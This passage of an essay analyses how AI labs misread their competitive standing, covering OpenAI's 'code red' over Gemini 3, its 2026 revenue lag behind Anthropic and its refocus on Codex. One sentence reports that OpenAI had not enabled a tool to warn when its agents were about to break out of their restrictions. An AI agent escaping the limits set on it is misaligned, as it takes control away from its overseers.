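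The hiring shows how quickly a rich company can act once it decides it is behind, but not what Meta's managers believed before the launch. They may have overestimated Llama 4, or they may have known its weaknesses and hoped a good ranking would distract from them.

### OpenAI watches Google

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its results in reasoning, mathematics and coding impressed outsiders. About two weeks later, Altman declared a code red of his own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing unnamed people, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* reports that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks.

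ChatGPT was still well ahead in users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini. Anyone who uses a service in a given week also counts as a user that month, so ChatGPT must have had at least 150 million more monthly users. Altman sounded the alarm about Google's progress while his main product was still leading, which suggests he was not complacent.

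Altman's memo is only partial evidence of what he believed. He wrote it to get employees to work harder, and the people who leaked it to reporters had their own reasons for doing so. He also told staff that a model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders couldn't check. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), Lightcap describes the alert as "a way of forcing company focus". If companies use such alerts routinely, this one is weaker evidence of how far ahead OpenAI thought Google was.

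Lightcap also said, eight days after the memo, that OpenAI lacked business tools such as coding assistants that connect to a company's own systems. Anthropic was already a favorite with business customers, especially software engineers. OpenAI's managers knew about the weakness that would soon hurt them most, but they made the consumer chatbot their first priority. Google was the rival getting the press attention, and it had the product most like ChatGPT.

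### OpenAI admits it fell behind

By April 2026 OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked why a company that seemed to be winning with consumers would turn toward business. The financial figures for the following months, given below, suggest an answer. The quarterly ones come from Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, and the annualized ones from eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026).

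| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Growth from the first quarter | 18% | More than 50% |
| Annualized revenue, reported in August | About $40 billion | More than $65 billion |

Altman admitted in August that OpenAI had made "missteps" and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Heath (2026) reported the admission in TIME, in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, and ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* quotes the same words.

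Like Polaroid, OpenAI had technology that its products didn't make the most of. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of the TIME article, attributes this error to ChatGPT's rapid growth, which had led the company to neglect programmers and businesses. Its models did well on leaderboards, but its researchers cared about whether a model could solve problems in laboratory conditions and paid too little attention to whether it could resume an interrupted task or work across many files.

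Altman gave another reason on a podcast, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In early 2025, OpenAI worried that its revenue wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for the chips it was ordering, so it started consumer and media businesses partly to use the chips if revenue fell short. Altman now finds this reasoning absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone expected. If he is right, one reason OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic had nothing to do with misjudging Anthropic. OpenAI underestimated demand for its own main product and took on too many other businesses as insurance.

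OpenAI then cut back its Atlas browser, Sora and a partnership with Disney, and moved computing power and staff to Codex, its coding agent. It also built Codex's abilities into a product called ChatGPT Work. Altman had ordered a weeks-long pause in December, but by spring it had become permanent. Several senior executives left, including Lightcap, though at least one departure followed health problems. It isn't clear how well the reorganization has worked. In August, Wheatley reported that OpenAI had told investors, without giving figures, that its growth had sped up since it launched new models in July.

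Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and interviewed more than 20 people, including investors and competitors, so the article doesn't depend on Altman alone. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive would benefit from describing mistakes as past and the remedy as under way. Admitting weakness in pretraining is more credible than admitting to too many projects, because pretraining is central to what OpenAI sells, while investors can easily forgive distraction.

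According to the same account, OpenAI also underestimated what its models could do, so it hadn't switched on a tool that could have warned it when its agents were about to break out of their restrictions. A lab can therefore overrate its position in the market while underrating the model it has just built. Moore and Healy's participants showed a similar combination on easy quizzes, where they slightly underestimated their own scores and overestimated their rank, but one company's troubles can't show that the cause was the same.

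### Why firms find out sooner than states

Customers regularly give a company evidence about its rivals. If programmers switch from Codex to Claude Code, OpenAI can see the loss in its usage figures within weeks and in its revenue within a quarter. Governments in an arms race get no comparable evidence because they aren't competing for customers. American agencies took almost four years, and needed satellite photographs, to correct their mistaken belief in a missile gap favoring the Soviet Union.

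Companies can also buy a competitor's product on the day it comes out and hire the people who built it. They can change course more easily than governments. Altman paused projects with a memo, whereas the American missile build-up continued after the belief in a missile gap had ended. A false alarm also does far less harm in business than one that leads a country to build an unnecessary nuclear arsenal. If OpenAI was wrong to fear Gemini 3, it lost a few months of advertising revenue and some work on agents.

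But customer data describe the products people already use. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, but that figure gave little information about the programmers who preferred a competitor. A successful old business can hide a weak new one for years, and the larger the old business, the longer this can last. Polaroid still earned more than 90% of its revenue from established products in 1997, four years before its bankruptcy.

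A research problem can also be slow to show up in sales. A lab that falls behind in pretraining may keep its customers until a rival releases a better model, and it knows no more than a government does about the rival's unreleased models. Revenue can fall for reasons unrelated to capability, such as price or poor customer service, so a company that treats sales as a ranking of models may fix the wrong problem.

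Governments could collect some of the same evidence. The United States, for example, could track which AI models programmers and companies in allied countries pay for, and why they switch. If American officials wrongly believed that the world prefers American AI, regular figures would quickly show the mistake. The figures would be of little use for judging a secret military program, because it has no customers.
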